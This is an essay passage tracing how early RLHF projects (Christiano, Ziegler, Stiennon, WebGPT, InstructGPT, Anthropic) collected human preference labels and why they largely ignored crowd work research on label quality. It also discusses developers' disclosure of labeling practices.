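Christiano and colleagues gave their contractors a task much like the small tasks on Mechanical Turk. Each contractor read a one- or two-sentence description of the task and then compared several hundred to several thousand pairs of clips. The clips lasted one to two seconds and an average answer took three to five seconds, so an experiment needed between 30 minutes and five hours of human work.

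Under the instructions, contractors had to play a video game for five minutes before judging clips of it, and to judge only what happened in the clip. They could answer "tie" if the clips looked equally good or "can't tell" if they were confused. For one of the robots, they had to prioritize movement to the right and use height as a tiebreaker.

Familiar problems still appeared in the video games, where Christiano and colleagues compared people with a simulated labeler that always chose the clip with the higher game score. The 5,500 human labels were often only about as useful as 3,300 simulated ones. The researchers suggested three possible reasons: mistakes, inconsistency between contractors who worked on the same run, and the contractors' uneven pace, which could concentrate labels on a narrow range of behavior. They thought a better system for outsourcing labels might fix the last two,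 but didn't mention that other researchers had spent a decade studying such systems.

The instructions could also improve the result. For a four-legged robot, human labels worked much better than simulated ones, apparently because the researchers had told contractors to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright. The labels therefore reflected the researchers' idea of good walking as well as the contractors' own judgment.

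Christiano and colleagues also allowed for mistakes in their formula. They assumed that a labeler answers at random 10 percent of the time, so the probability of choosing A over B became

P(A chosen) = 0.9 × σ(r_A − r_B) + 0.05

This allowance for error is exactly what Crowd-BT, the 2013 method for ranking items from crowd workers' comparisons, predicts for a worker with a reliability of 95 percent. Christiano and colleagues did not cite Crowd-BT, and they gave every labeler the same error rate instead of estimating one for each. Even with a single rate, if A's score is four points higher than B's, the allowance cuts the effect of an accidental click on B to about a quarter of its effect under the usual loss. Ziegler and colleagues left the allowance out of their formulas, as did Stiennon and colleagues.

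The next table compares crowd work methods with the practices of the early projects. "Adopted" means that a project used a method much as requesters had. "Reached independently" means that there is some evidence that the method came from another source. "Absent" means that none of the five projects in the citation count reported using the method.

| Crowd work method | Status | Project |
|---|---|---|
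| Testing workers before the job | Adopted | InstructGPT |
| Majority vote of several workers | Adopted for evaluation | Ziegler and colleagues |
| Asking workers what they think of the job | Adopted | WebGPT |
| Hidden gold questions | Adapted to subjective tasks | Ziegler and colleagues |
| Giving several workers the same items to check consistency | Adapted to teach labelers as well | Stiennon and colleagues |
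| Comparisons instead of ratings | Reached independently | Christiano and colleagues |
| Choosing which pairs to label next | Reached independently | Christiano and colleagues |
| Splitting a large task into parts | Probably reached independently | OpenAI's book summaries |
| Estimating each worker's reliability in the training formula | Absent | |
| Having workers explain and sort their disagreements | Absent | |
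| Paying workers according to their peers' answers | Absent | |

The evidence for independent discovery varies. Christiano and colleagues asked people to compare clips instead of scoring them because people's comparisons were more consistent. The work they cite on comparison comes from statistics, psychology and chess ratings. They trained three reward models and asked people about the pairs of clips on which the models' predictions differed most. They took this idea from earlier work on robots and reinforcement learning. In some tasks, it worked worse than picking pairs at random.

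The book project resembles CrowdForge, the system that divided an encyclopedia article among workers. But OpenAI's researchers were following a 2018 OpenAI proposal by Paul Christiano and two colleagues for supervising AI on tasks too large for a person to judge directly. Both groups wanted reliable work on something no single worker could do alone, so it isn't surprising that they arrived at similar procedures.

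The WebGPT researchers asked contractors how much they agreed with five statements: that the instructions were clear, that the task was enjoyable, that it was repetitive, that the pay was fair, and that they were glad to have done the work. They also asked what would make the task more engaging. Crowd work researchers had long urged requesters to ask such questions. But an employer's survey gives workers less power than Turkopticon did, because the employer decides what to ask and publish.

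Stiennon and colleagues came closest to using individual reliability. Labelers used a nine-point scale to mark which summary was better and how sure they were. The researchers estimated how sure each labeler had to be for the labeler's choices to match their own 80 percent of the time. They used only choices above this level to pick the best reward model, but they did not use these estimates to weight the training data.

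It is hard to say how much the absent methods would have helped. Dropping the weaker labelers' data did not improve Stiennon and colleagues' reward model, which suggests that weighting the data more finely might have helped only a little. Sorting disagreements looks more promising, because it could have shown that labelers and researchers held different standards, as they did in the copying case.

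### Vendors, colleagues and labelers

Gold questions probably reached RLHF through a vendor. Ziegler and colleagues wrote that Scale AI had made significant changes to its usual quality systems to handle subjective tasks and return labels quickly. Scale therefore had such systems before the project began, and OpenAI could benefit from gold questions without reading about them. Ziegler and colleagues also wrote that Scale did not show customers the details of its extra quality control work, so customers would have found it difficult to learn which methods they were paying for, let alone where Scale had found them.

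Later projects combined vendors with freelancers. Stiennon and colleagues recruited through the freelancing site Upwork and two labeling companies, Scale and Lionbridge. They built their own labeling website instead of using Mechanical Turk so they could adapt the interface to each kind of task. The WebGPT researchers first recruited ten people from Upwork, who supplied about a quarter of the data, then used Surge AI, whose 46 contractors supplied the rest. The researchers thanked four Surge staff members by name for help with data collection.

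Natural language processing is another likely route. Snow and colleagues presented their 2008 tests of voting on Mechanical Turk at one of that field's main conferences, and researchers there went on to build many datasets with crowd workers. Someone trained in the field could have learned to collect several labels per item and measure agreement without attending HCOMP. Reference lists would not record that kind of training, so this route remains a plausible guess.

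The clearest transfer was between the RLHF projects. Six of the eight researchers who wrote Ziegler and colleagues' paper also worked on the summarization project that followed. They made two main changes to data collection, labeling in batches and keeping in closer contact with labelers, in response to their own earlier failures. Some labelers moved between projects too, and would have brought a good deal of practical knowledge with them. At least six of the people Stiennon and colleagues thanked for labeling summaries also appear in the acknowledgments for InstructGPT.

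It is less clear whether anyone on these teams had a background in crowd work research. Anthropic's list of contributions to the conversation project names the staff who managed crowd workers and built the feedback interface. These credits show that the company took the work seriously, but they don't show what research its staff had read.

### Three attempts to connect the fields

Jennifer Wortman Vaughan, a researcher at Microsoft, wrote *Making Better Use of the Crowd* (2018) for machine learning researchers. She reviewed studies of how honest crowd workers are, how they respond to pay and how they communicate with each other, and turned the findings into practical advice. The survey appeared in a leading machine learning journal a year before Ziegler and colleagues' paper. None of the four later papers in the citation count refers to it.

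In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell, then at OpenAI, argued that training AI on human judgments raises questions about people that machine learning can't answer. They wanted to know how well people judge arguments by default, whether researchers can tell good judges from bad ones, whether people who judge well on one subject also judge well on others, and whether training makes people better judges. They proposed to study these questions in experiments with only human participants, before AI systems were good enough to take part.

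Crowd work researchers had asked similar questions about selecting and training workers. Irving and Askell considered a harder case, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a person judges which is right. The judge may know far less about the subject than either system. Gold questions can test whether the judge is paying attention, but they are a poor test of whether a skilled argument could mislead the judge.

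Their article also shows that a missing citation does little to rule out influence. Irving coauthored Ziegler and colleagues' paper and advised Stiennon and colleagues on early versions of their project, yet neither paper cites the article. Askell later joined Anthropic, where she helped design the feedback interface and built systems for collecting more and better data. Both could easily have brought the article's ideas to this work.

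*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, by Stephen Casper and colleagues (2023), treats problems with the people who give feedback as a main topic, alongside problems with reward models and policies. It describes some of the human problems, such as carelessness and the choice of unrepresentative labelers, as tractable, and others as fundamental, including the difficulty of judging work beyond the labeler's ability. The InstructGPT method was already well known when the review appeared, so the review could influence later projects but not the ones that had set the pattern.

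### Why the fields stayed apart

Separate conferences explain only part of the gap. Christiano and colleagues published at a machine learning conference, and a researcher who followed only such conferences could miss what appeared at CSCW. But much of the relevant work was easier to find. Sheng and colleagues published their comparison of new and repeated labels at a data mining conference, and Vaughan's survey appeared in a machine learning journal, yet nobody cited either.

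Vendors made it possible to buy labels without studying how to produce them. This explanation fits Ziegler and colleagues' project well, but it fits Stiennon and colleagues' much less, since they trained labelers themselves and still cited almost nothing on the subject. They may have felt little need for other people's experience because by then they had their own.

Data work also has low status in the field, according to *"Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work"* (2021). Nithya Sambasivan and colleagues interviewed 53 people who built AI for uses such as health care and farming in India, Africa and the United States. More than nine in ten had seen data problems cause further problems later in a project. The interviewees said rewards and recognition went mainly to work on models.

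The early RLHF researchers don't fit this description very well. Ziegler and colleagues named data quality as the factor that limited their results, and Stiennon and colleagues spent thousands of labeler hours and much of their own time improving it. Low status may have affected them more subtly. Researchers can care a great deal about their data and still regard collecting it as a practical skill learned on the job, rather than a subject with its own literature.

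Another explanation is that comparing long answers is a different problem from labeling photographs. The WebGPT researchers made roughly this point when they chose not to split their comparisons into parts. Anthropic's researchers found a further difference when they asked their model about the origin of the word "gaol." The reply contained small mistakes that they thought most readers would miss unless they checked. They concluded that human feedback stops correcting a model once its errors become subtle enough. Older research on labeling offers little help with this, because earlier labels don't make an image more misleading.

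This explanation doesn't work for the first project, in which Christiano and colleagues' contractors quickly compared two-second clips under simple rules. The researchers still cited no crowd work research. The older findings remain relevant despite the difference, because a labeler with ten minutes and a graduate degree can still misread an instruction or hurry when paid by the task.

Cost may better explain why the gap began. Christiano and colleagues calculated that 5,000 labels took about five hours and would cost $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for the computing. At such prices, researchers can buy more labels to make up for mistakes. For their best-known result, a simulated robot that learned to do backflips, Christiano and colleagues gave all 900 answers themselves in less than an hour.

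That calculation changes for long answers. At WebGPT's average of ten minutes per comparison, 5,000 comparisons would take 833 hours and cost about $6,000 at the same wage. WebGPT's contractors mostly had degrees and would presumably have cost more. By the time labels were expensive enough to justify looking for better methods, the researchers had a working procedure and colleagues who knew how to run it. This account is only an inference from their budgets and choices, but it fits the sequence of projects better than any of the other explanations does alone.

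### What developers disclose

Outsiders can check for borrowed methods only if developers describe how they collect labels. The early projects were fairly open. Ziegler and colleagues released code and some of their labels, and printed their instructions in full. Stiennon and colleagues released 64,832 comparisons along with their evaluation data. Anthropic's researchers promised to release the preference data from the conversation project and complained that other groups doing similar work often did not release theirs.

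They also suggested that an independent organization with legal, ethical and cultural expertise could create a high-quality set of preferences for everyone to use, and that a wider public could take part in its decisions. In their view, private companies were making these decisions out of public view, under the control of people with a financial interest in the outcome.

*Llama 2* (Touvron et al., 2023) describes how Meta tested annotators' reading, writing and agreement with its guidelines, and how it collected more than a million comparisons in weekly batches. Meta released the model but not the comparisons, so readers could not examine what the annotators preferred.

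Casper and colleagues recommended that developers disclose how they select and train labelers, what kind of feedback they collect and how they check it. Most of this would fit on a few pages. Lambert observed that, as of 2026, there was still no openly released model with both its full preference data and such an account.

Research papers have drawn more openly on crowd work studies. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) adapted gold questions to preference data, and Eckman and colleagues (2026) applied survey research to labeling. Both papers were written to connect the subjects, so they can't show how often RLHF papers typically do so, but they do show that a developer who looks for these methods can now find them easily.

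Anthropic's researchers expected companies to cite user privacy as a reason for keeping preference data secret. Privacy is a fair reason not to publish conversations, but it hardly applies to instructions, entrance tests, pay rates or agreement figures. The commercial objection is more serious, because competitors can learn from detailed instructions how a company wants its model to behave. A company could address this objection by publishing how many people judged each comparison, how often they agreed and what they earned, while keeping the instructions private.
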